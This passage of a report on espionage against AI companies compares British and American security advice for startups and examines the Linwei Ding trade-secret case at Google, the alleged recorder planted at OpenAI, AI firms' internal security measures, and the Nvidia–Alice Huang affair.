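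The government was right about the dates. Secure Innovation began in May 2021, after the committee had heard most of its evidence, so the report is of limited use in assessing the programme. But the creation of NPSA, a new authority with a wider remit, doesn't show that the government has solved the problem of resources. If NPSA has to cover universities, event venues and thousands of technology companies, each may still get very little of its time.

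To judge the programme, members of Parliament would need to know how many reviews companies have completed and what those companies changed. Innovate UK already requires a follow-up after six months, so it should be able to report how many companies started screening applicants or restricted access to their most valuable assets. It could publish these totals without identifying any company.

### The British and American designs compared

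British founders have an easier starting point than American ones because NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre publish their advice under one name. American founders may find separate material from the FBI, the Counterintelligence Center and military investigators. Britain doesn't quite have a single point of contact, though. Innovate UK handles applications for a review, while the business department's new Economic Security Advisory Service gathers advice from NPSA, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Intellectual Property Office. A founder who suspects an employee may not know which of them to contact.

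The subsidy is a clearer advantage. A British startup can pay £500 to have a professional visit its office and ask who checks visitors and new recruits. The FBI does not normally offer such a visit. David Feith's proposed assessments would come closer, but only for companies that had crossed his threshold. Britain accepts small companies below it, provided they work in an eligible field and apply while grants remain.

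Britain also separates security advice from criminal investigation more than the United States does. The British reviewer is a private professional, and MI5 has no power of arrest. An FBI agent who advises a company may later arrest one of its employees. Founders with many foreign staff may therefore find it easier to let a British reviewer in.

The separation is incomplete because NPSA is part of MI5, which investigates spies. Selected people at NPSA, the National Cyber Security Centre, Innovate UK and the business department can see the reviewer's report, which may describe a company's weaknesses in detail. Innovate UK says the scheme's data will be used only to run, evaluate and improve the scheme, and founders have to trust that assurance.

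Separation also has a drawback for a company that really has been approached. An FBI agent who hears about the consultant in Singapore can start looking into the call directly. A British reviewer can advise the founder to report the call, but the founder then has to explain it again to MI5 or the police.

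## Google and Linwei Ding: from company detection to FBI investigation and trial

The most detailed public record of an AI company's internal inquiry becoming an FBI case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Google discovered his copying, passed its findings to the FBI within days and sent its investigators to testify at his trial. In August 2026 the judge overturned the jury's verdict of economic espionage, leaving Ding convicted only of theft of trade secrets.

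### Two jobs at once

Ding moved from China to California at 23 and worked at two chip design firms before Google hired him in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he signed an agreement in February of that year not to take outside work that conflicted with Google's business, and he started in May. He wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him access to confidential designs for the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

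The Wire China, which reported on the trial, traced Ding's search for another job to August 2020, when he began talking to a recruiter in China. Over the next two years the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience in developing AI chips, and another worried that he was too used to Google's own systems. This looks like ordinary headhunting, unlike the approach of the fake recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin, who pay their targets for reports.

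In spring 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a startup that wanted a chief technology officer. Ding spoke with its head, Yuan Ye, in May. He copied confidential Google material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into 129 PDF files, and uploaded this first batch to a personal account on 21 May. Rongshu offered him the job in June, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 that prosecutors later called trade secrets.

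In August Yuan asked whether Ding knew Google's internal document library and would describe it to Rongshu's software team. Ding said it would be better to talk once he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was after someone left the job. The law generally lets engineers take their general skills to a new employer, but Ding still worked at Google and was also storing the documents.

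From late October 2022, Ding spent five months in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. His main series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023. By the end of that month he had left Rongshu and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds and trains new startups, with his own company, Zhisuan. It proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. He listed as a reference a Google vice president who had never met him, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had set up.

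Ding did not tell Google about either company. Over the year he had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

### Nineteen months before Google found the uploads

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google's security team noticed. The Wire China reported that he uploaded 66 files and that some contained information about Google employees, so the team suspected he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. On 8 December, a senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and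 deleted everything confidential, and Fuller closed the case.

Over the next 18 days, Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer and resigned. On 29 December, Google's security staff received a tip that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at a MiraclePlus investor conference in November. They suspended his network access, remotely locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, where they found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

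The search came 587 days, or a little over 19 months, after the first upload. The alert in early December, about 18 and a half months after that upload, concerned different files, and Fuller's inquiry ended without uncovering the main theft. When Google did uncover it, almost eight months had passed since the last of the main uploads.

Google had the evidence much earlier because it logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive. Prosecutors say Ding's way of copying helped him avoid immediate detection, so automatic checks may have found little to flag. But someone reviewing the logs could have found his transfers at any time after May 2022.

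Google's best chance to do so was on 8 December. Fuller knew that Ding had moved company files to a personal account, and the search that exposed Ding three weeks later was already possible, but Fuller relied on Ding's word instead. MiraclePlus had also published an account of the November conference the day after it took place, which named Ding and described his work at Google. Although no company can monitor the internet for every employee's name, an investigator could have searched for Ding's once he was under suspicion.

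Other signs were weaker. Fuller testified that the room behind Ding was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. It was 9am in California and 1am in China. Someone else had scanned Ding's badge at his Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December, which made it look as though he was there. Fuller could have asked where he was, although a dark room alone doesn't prove he was abroad. Ding's long stay in China the previous winter is an even weaker sign, because many engineers have family there. Google told staff to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access from China.

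### Google's inquiry and the FBI's warrants

Google didn't need a warrant for any of its investigation, because it was reading its own logs, watching its own camera footage and questioning its own staff. The employee who had scanned Ding's badge told investigators that Ding had asked for this while he was travelling. On 4 January 2024 security staff collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his home. By then Google could show that the files had left its network and that Ding had hidden where he was.

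Google couldn't search Ding's house or his own computers, but the FBI could with a judge's permission. Within days of the tip, Google gave the FBI its findings. Agents searched Ding's home on 6 January and seized his devices. A week later they used a second warrant to get the contents of his two personal accounts, even though Google hosted them. In one account, agents found more than 1,000 files of confidential Google information.

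At about 6am on a Saturday, 18 police officers and FBI agents arrived to search Ding's house. They broke down the door with a battering ram and handcuffed him at gunpoint while his wife and five-year-old son were home. Two agents then questioned him in a car. They told him he was not under arrest and was free to travel, but they took his passport. They never gave him the Miranda warning, which tells a suspect in custody about the rights to silence and a lawyer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that no reasonable person would have felt free to leave, and barred prosecutors from using Ding's answers. Prosecutors could still use the evidence found on his devices, because he had given up his passwords voluntarily.

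A private employer doesn't have to give that warning, and the jury heard Fuller's full account of the video call, including Ding's denial that he had another job. If agents had told Fuller what to ask, Ding's lawyers could have argued that Fuller was acting for the government and had to follow its rules. Companies therefore have a practical reason to finish their own interviews before calling the FBI.

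The defence lawyers still made a broader version of that argument. One told the jury that the case was about "two powerful entities" that had joined forces against an individual. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria warned the defence that portraying Google and the government as partners created a "grave danger" that he would let the jury hear the suppressed interview. The dates don't support the idea of a joint operation, at least at the start, because Fuller opened and closed his inquiry weeks before Google went to the FBI.

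Once Google called, the FBI moved quickly, searching Ding's house eight days after the tip and one day before his flight, which he could not have caught without a passport. In the US Department of Justice's arrest announcement, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the FBI said that an established relationship with a company speeds up such investigations. That is plausible here, because Google's security staff could give agents logs, footage and a witness almost at once. A 40-person startup with no investigators, and perhaps only a few months of logs, shouldn't expect a search within eight days.

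The case is weaker evidence that the FBI's awareness work helps. Google's discovery began with a tip about a conference, and the public account of it includes no FBI warning about Ding. Years of briefings may have taught Google's staff whom to call, but a company of its size would probably have known anyway.

Ding was also unusually easy to expose. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" with technology he was accused of stealing. Ding claimed on stage in Beijing to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of this size. A foreign agent following an intelligence officer's instructions would not advertise like that, so Google might not have received a tip about one.

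A grand jury indicted Ding on 5 March 2024, and agents arrested him the next day, 68 days after Google found the uploads.

### Two crimes, seven categories of secrets

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025, they replaced that indictment with a 14-count one. They sorted the material into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each. The espionage counts added a claim about whom Ding had meant to help.

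The table compares what prosecutors must prove for each crime. For both, they must show that the defendant took, copied or knowingly received a trade secret without permission.

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, a body it controls, or someone acting for it |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
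| State of mind about the benefit | The thief intends it | The thief intends it or knows it will follow |
| Harm to the owner | The thief intends it or knows it will follow | Not required |
| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

To be a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't have it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. Ding's lawyers focused on this definition. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported their argument that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. The lawyers also said that Google labelled its files inconsistently, had marked a cartoon as confidential and had already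 published some of the technology in patents. Prosecutors pointed to Google's guards, badge checks and network monitoring. Their experts testified that the documents would let a rival "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

The jury sided with the prosecutors, but a startup that lets every employee and contractor open every file might have no trade secrets, in the legal sense, for the FBI to protect.

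Before the trial, Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the alleged theft and that he had not disclosed anything to a government. Chhabria refused in June 2025, holding that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He found that the prosecutors' evidence of intent, a Zhisuan memo about marketing to public universities and city governments, was enough at that stage.

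Chhabria was already doubtful about the rest, calling it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. At a hearing that April, he had also said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. Casey Boome, a prosecutor, told the jury that starting a company in China or wanting China to succeed was not a crime. The defence later argued that the prosecution had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, but the judge rejected the claim.

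### How the espionage convictions fell

The trial opened on 12 January 2026. On 29 January, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, which remained true for less than seven months.

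The prosecution had considerable evidence that Ding wanted to do business with the Chinese state. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited the central government's plans for AI. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and reported that it would invest 10 million yuan alongside others. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers. In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard. Prosecutors argued that he meant to help two government-controlled bodies develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

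Espionage requires the intent or knowledge to exist at the time of the theft, and nearly all of Ding's dealings with state bodies came later. In the indictment, prosecutors dated every espionage count between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, when he was uploading the documents. The dealings took place between September and December 2023. On 29 June 2026, Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan during the uploads (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). The judge did not decide until August whether Ding had also meant to benefit the state.

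To bridge the gap, Boome argued for the prosecution that a jury could reasonably infer the earlier plan from the later one, and that Ding might have thought of working with state bodies as early as May 2022. But at that time Ding was being considered for a job at someone else's startup and had no company of his own to offer the state. His behaviour in late 2023 fits just as well with a new founder discovering that government bodies buy a lot of computing. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

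The other way was to treat the December 2023 downloads as a separate theft, since by then Ding was courting state customers. Prosecutors could point to the indictment, which included downloading among the charged acts. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen this information, and that he didn't see how moving it to another device could be stealing it again. He added that the prosecutors had never told the jury the December downloads were a theft. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said they "could have cured it with a few sentences" at trial, though they would still have had to persuade Chhabria that downloading the same files again could be a second theft.

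On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts, partly because of the dates. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He thought that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

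On this view, a business plan that names state customers shows where a founder hopes to find money. Applicants to a talent programme likewise tell the sponsor what it wants to hear. Ding's promise to help China also referred to the country, whereas the crime requires a benefit to its government or a body the government controls.

This reasoning is less convincing than the point about dates. A state-owned company that buys a working supercomputer benefits from it, whatever the seller's motive, and knowing about that benefit is enough for the crime. Chhabria accepted in 2025 that a plan to serve government bodies could count. If Ding had written the same memo and application before his first upload, prosecutors would have had a much stronger case.

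A judge can acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict only if no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). Ding's incompetence seems to have helped him. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) also conclude, in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, that poor timing and ineptitude can undermine proof that a thief meant to help a state.

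### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. In a separate case, Ji Li Huang, who tried to buy the formula for foam glass insulation in Missouri, received 18 months in prison.

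The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. At trial, prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the secrets to anyone, or even that he reopened the notes after uploading them. Information could still have reached China, since he could have described what he remembered to Rongshu's engineers. But the court had to punish what prosecutors could prove, which was the theft of secrets that nobody had yet used to build anything.

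The government could appeal the August acquittal, and a higher court could then restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal. The only appeal reported by 19 October was Ding's own, against his theft conviction, which MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* mentions.

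That day the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, the investment company behind MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a partnership owned by one of the funds. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department acted under a January 2023 law on significant thefts of American trade secrets, which covers those who benefit from a theft as well as those who take part. It didn't have to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, so the August acquittal didn't prevent the sanctions. The treatment of MiraclePlus is harder to reconcile with the trial, where prosecutors presented it as one of the organisations Ding had deceived.

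The Justice Department also gave up another economic espionage case that summer. It had pursued the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned business, for 15 years before the trial began on 7 July 2026. One week later, prosecutors permanently dropped the charges without explaining why, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. An AI company that reports an employee to the FBI can therefore more realistically expect a theft prosecution than a court finding that a foreign state was involved. The difference may matter little to the company, because the FBI can use the same search warrants to look for its files under either charge.

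## OpenAI's hidden recorder and the security teams inside AI companies

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches rooms for listening devices, swept an executive conference room in San Francisco and found a recorder plugged into the back of a television. It was a small circuit board hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI took about two days to find it, compared with the more than 19 months Google took to find the files that Linwei Ding had copied. This comparison slightly favors OpenAI, since its team was searching a room for an object, while Google had to notice a pattern in its logs. Nine days after the sweep, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty.

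### From the sweep to the arrest

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had been a legal US resident since 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025 after five years at Meta. He had no authority to enter the room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used it to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

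*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI agent's affidavit, which alleges that in August Alfozan asked an AI tool used by OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design an audio recorder with live listening and an encrypted memory card, then a second and third unit. The FBI connects the account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and internet addresses. Prosecutors have not charged his wife. Cameras placed him near the room on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on the 28th, the same date as the recorder's software.

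The room had no camera of its own that day, so there is no footage of anyone installing the recorder. The evidence from 5 October is stronger. By then the room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television after OpenAI had removed the recorder. The same day he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his identification and a second board of the same make, and took the board. After collecting the bag the next day, Alfozan reported a credit card, about $500 in cash, sunglasses and other items stolen, but he did not list the board.

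OpenAI has not said when it called the FBI. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI called after finding the device, then worked with agents to time Alfozan's dismissal so it would not disrupt their investigation. In a statement quoted in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI mentions identifying the employee, with help from its own AI models, before it mentions the referral to the FBI. OpenAI may therefore have had a suspect when it called, which was probably within days of the sweep.

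Before 9 October OpenAI also put Alfozan on leave, suspended his network access, took back his equipment and barred him from parts of the office. Forlini does not date these steps, and treats Alfozan's return to the room on 5 October as a continued breakdown in security. Forlini may be right, or OpenAI and the FBI may have deliberately let Alfozan move around for a few days, since the visit gave prosecutors their best footage. Waiting would have been less risky for OpenAI than for most employers, because OpenAI already had the recorder.

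If FBI agents had asked OpenAI's staff to search the bag, the defence could still argue in court that the agents needed a warrant. But security staff who find an unattended bag have an ordinary reason to look inside for the owner's name.

On 9 October OpenAI fired Alfozan and the FBI arrested him. According to the FBI, he, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia via Istanbul.

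### A wiretapping charge and a suspicion of spying

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, for using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. The maximum sentence is five years. The charge suits the evidence because it covers attempts. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files, so it is unclear whether the device ever captured a meeting. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that anyone discussed a trade secret or that Alfozan meant to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge overturned that verdict in August for lack of evidence of such intent.

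Officials went further in their public statements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of "foreign threats" in the Justice Department's announcement. Attorney General Todd Blanche described an alleged attempt by "a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". But Tucker noted that the complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings.

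The suspicion of a Saudi role comes largely from his contacts. In October prosecutors cited his frequent communication with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors said this person had invited him to join the kingdom's AI programme, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In November prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Investigators also found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Prosecutors say his intended use of them "remains under investigation", according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a New York Times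 investigation published that December.

None of this proves that Alfozan worked for the Saudi state. A royal hiring for an AI programme has an innocent reason to recruit an MIT-trained engineer, and accepting such a job is generally lawful. The files he allegedly uploaded may not have contained any trade secrets. Even if he did plant the recorder, he could have wanted to sell what he heard to a competitor or use it himself. Still, his Saudi contacts give investigators good reason to keep looking.

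Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign government. In a motion for his release, his lawyers wrote that prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent for Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes the motion. Acting for a foreign government inside the United States without notifying the Justice Department is a separate crime, which prosecutors can charge even if nobody stole anything. The admission, as the defence describes it, covers only what investigators had found by November. Prosecutors replied that the defence was presuming "without support" that their investigation was complete.

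### The dispute over bail

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse has ruled both for and against jailing Alfozan before trial. On 19 October he ordered Alfozan held, finding a significant risk that he would not return to court. The defence had argued that Alfozan was an immigrant within weeks of becoming a citizen. Tse was troubled by a document in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay any bail in full. He asked whether the offer would still apply at $10 million and compared it to a blank cheque.

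Consulates often help citizens in jail, and the offer doesn't make Alfozan a foreign agent. But bail works by giving defendants something to lose. If the Saudi government had put up all the money, Alfozan could have fled without losing any of his own.

On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan must pay half himself, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must also wear an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan had been spying for the Saudi government. Tse was ruling on bail, and a jury will have to decide the wiretapping charge on different evidence.

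The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, gave him an incentive to abandon the United States, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The court set a hearing for 3 December.

### Former spies, locked rooms and monitored staff

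The team that found the recorder is part of a larger security effort. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI before he joined in August 2025. The company has also hired from the CIA, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who served twice as the CIA's deputy director. Constantin takes these details from a Financial Times investigation. People with these backgrounds know how a recruiter picks a target and whom to contact at the FBI.

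AI companies have also redesigned their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such rules need a lock or a guard to enforce them. Only executives and their assistants could book the room where OpenAI found the recorder, but Alfozan was able to walk in on 5 October.

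Someone who gets into an office may still be blocked by restrictions on data. Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets, according to The Korea Daily, so a foreign service would have to recruit two people, or one who could talk a colleague into approving the request. Google has used an AI system, Facade, since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour in staff activity and document access logs. It was already in use when Ding made his uploads, which Google found only after a tip. Software that looks for unusual access may not flag an engineer who opens documents needed for the job.

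Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets its personnel strictly. Vetting would probably have found little cause for concern about Alfozan, who had good degrees, legal residence and five years at another large technology company. If he did plan to bug OpenAI, he may not have thought of it until long after he was hired.

Monitoring logs that help catch a spy can also expose an employee who is collecting documents about a safety problem for a regulator. If staff come to see the internal risk team as a hunt for leakers, they will be slower to tell it about strange conversations they have had.

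### Staff advice and the woman at the gym

The Korea Daily, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security briefings describe an old Russian method for finding out what might compromise an American diplomat. The Russians sent women to the diplomat's hotel room with champagne, and if that failed, they tried other women and then men. The Korea Daily also reports that the leading AI companies require staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe their whiteboards so that cleaners can't pass on what is written there.

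The New York Times found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice in 2026 on meeting strangers. The advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Avoiding strangers is hard, because researchers go to conferences largely to meet people they don't know. Advice about what to do after an odd encounter is probably more useful.

Some companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. This would be a poor rule, because a married man has more to fear from blackmail than a single one, and women can be targets too. It would also expose companies to lawsuits, since federal law forbids employers to discriminate by sex, and California's law also covers marital status.

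An engineer in Google's AI division told the Times, on condition of anonymity, that a woman approached him at an Equinox gym in New York earlier in 2026. She said she came from a small town in California, close to where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. Something "felt off" to him, and he reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy.

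A second person confirmed the engineer's account to the newspaper, but that doesn't necessarily support Google's conclusion about the woman, and the grounds for that conclusion are not public. IANS does not report an arrest or say which country or company she might have worked for. The Times found that both competitors and governments spy on AI companies. Still, staff training is meant to make people notice coincidences like a stranger who happens to share their small-town background and then turns up again with an invitation. The engineer lost nothing by reporting it, and Google got a description it could compare with others.

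A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to reach a target, had nearly doubled in a year. IANS's account of the Times report gives no starting number. Employees are also likely to report encounters they would once have dismissed, after a year of new advice and a much-publicised arrest at OpenAI.

### What only the state can add

OpenAI could examine the recorder, its own footage and its own logs, and it worked out from them who had probably planted the device. It could not search Alfozan's home or order another company to hand over his private accounts. Investigators need a court's approval to do either. Gioino could not establish whether the chatbot account was with OpenAI's own ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI held some of the best evidence of the alleged crime against it. It would still have had good reason to let the FBI get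 a warrant, as agents did for Ding's accounts at Google, because customers expect their conversations to stay private.

The state also has a better chance than a company of finding out whom a suspect is working for. A company can see an employee's messages on its own systems, while spy agencies can intercept communications abroad and ask their sources inside a foreign government. The Americans first learned of James Harper's missile sales in Warsaw from such a source. Spy agencies can tell a company, for example, that the friendly investor its engineer met last month has used three other names. How much they may share is a separate problem, and a large one in the Nvidia affair. Their powers also don't guarantee an answer. By early December, two months after Alfozan's arrest, prosecutors had still not charged him with working for anyone.

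The power to arrest also belongs to the state. OpenAI could take away Alfozan's badge and laptop but couldn't stop him from flying to Istanbul. Google's security team had no power to make the woman from the gym show a passport, though it could advise its engineer not to have lunch with her.

A company also cannot protect its staff very far from its own offices. In November, US prosecutors obtained an indictment of a Russian man for allegedly surveilling employees of a Silicon Valley defence company and collecting information about them, according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. An employer is unlikely to spot such a person unless an employee does, and private guards who followed him could face legal action.

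### Startups without a security team

A 40-person startup faces some of the same spying methods as OpenAI, but it won't have a team that sweeps its meeting rooms, and it can't outbid OpenAI for a retired FBI agent. The recorder's hardware was a thumb-sized hobbyist board with a microphone. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, and its software may have been, but anyone with a little technical skill could build something similar with a chatbot's help.

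Some of the large companies' precautions cost almost nothing. A startup can lock its meeting room, wipe its whiteboards and occasionally check behind the television for hidden recorders. It can require two people to approve any download of its model weights, although in a small office the second person is often a friend who will approve without checking. It can also pay a private investigator to check a senior hire, or a specialist to sweep the office before a sensitive negotiation. But these are occasional purchases, and the startup will still have nobody who regularly compares this month's suspicious approaches to staff with last month's.

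Investors could fill part of the gap. A venture capital firm with 30 AI startups could employ one experienced security officer to serve them all. That officer might notice if the same woman had approached engineers at three of the startups. The startups would need to trust the officer not to pass secrets between them, especially if they compete.

The large companies' security teams may even put smaller companies at greater risk. If OpenAI and Google become hard to penetrate, a foreign service may turn to startups and suppliers that know some of the same things. The agencies also lose experienced people when large AI companies hire from them, and startups depend on the agencies more than OpenAI does. The Google engineer had a security team to consult about the woman at the gym. If Google's findings about her stayed inside Google, a startup engineer who met her a month later would have had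 only a suspicion that something was wrong.

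## Nvidia and the limits on warning an employer about a suspected agent

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November 2026 after news reports that he had had a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. He was out of the job for 11 days (Betz, *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, 2026). Some officials had reportedly known of the suspicion for about a year, but Huang told senators that nobody in government had warned him.

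The woman, Alice Huang, is not related to Jensen Huang. She is an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors have not charged her, and China denies the claim. Jensen Huang told House lawmakers that he did not believe she was a spy, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). The intelligence behind the suspicion is secret, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. But agencies nearly always have to decide whether to warn a company before they are certain, so outsiders can still ask whether officials should have warned Nvidia.

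### What officials knew and what Nvidia heard

US intelligence agencies kept Alice Huang under electronic surveillance for at least a year, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). They came to believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to learn about American AI chips, and possibly to get Jensen Huang to push for selling the best ones to China. Officials reportedly briefed President Trump on her relationship with Jensen Huang in 2025, and he chose not to act. Figliuzzi (2026), a former head of FBI counterintelligence, gives a similar date in *The Nvidia Honeypot*, but he cites the *New York Times* for the briefing and does not independently confirm it.

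According to The Conversation's *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn't Stop Jensen* (2026), Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, described the finding in a memo in late March 2026. The memo circulated among senior policymakers more than seven months before Nvidia's board announced an inquiry.

Nvidia knew something was wrong at Megaspeed well before that. In late summer 2025 its general counsel, Tim Teter, called a senior Commerce Department official to ask whether the department had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) cites Bloomberg for this account. Bloomberg also reported that Commerce staff then faced restrictions on investigating Megaspeed. The detention of a customer's executive gave Nvidia good reason to look into that customer. But people at Nvidia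 could easily have assumed that the trouble was over chip smuggling, without realizing that a spy service might be interested in their chief executive.

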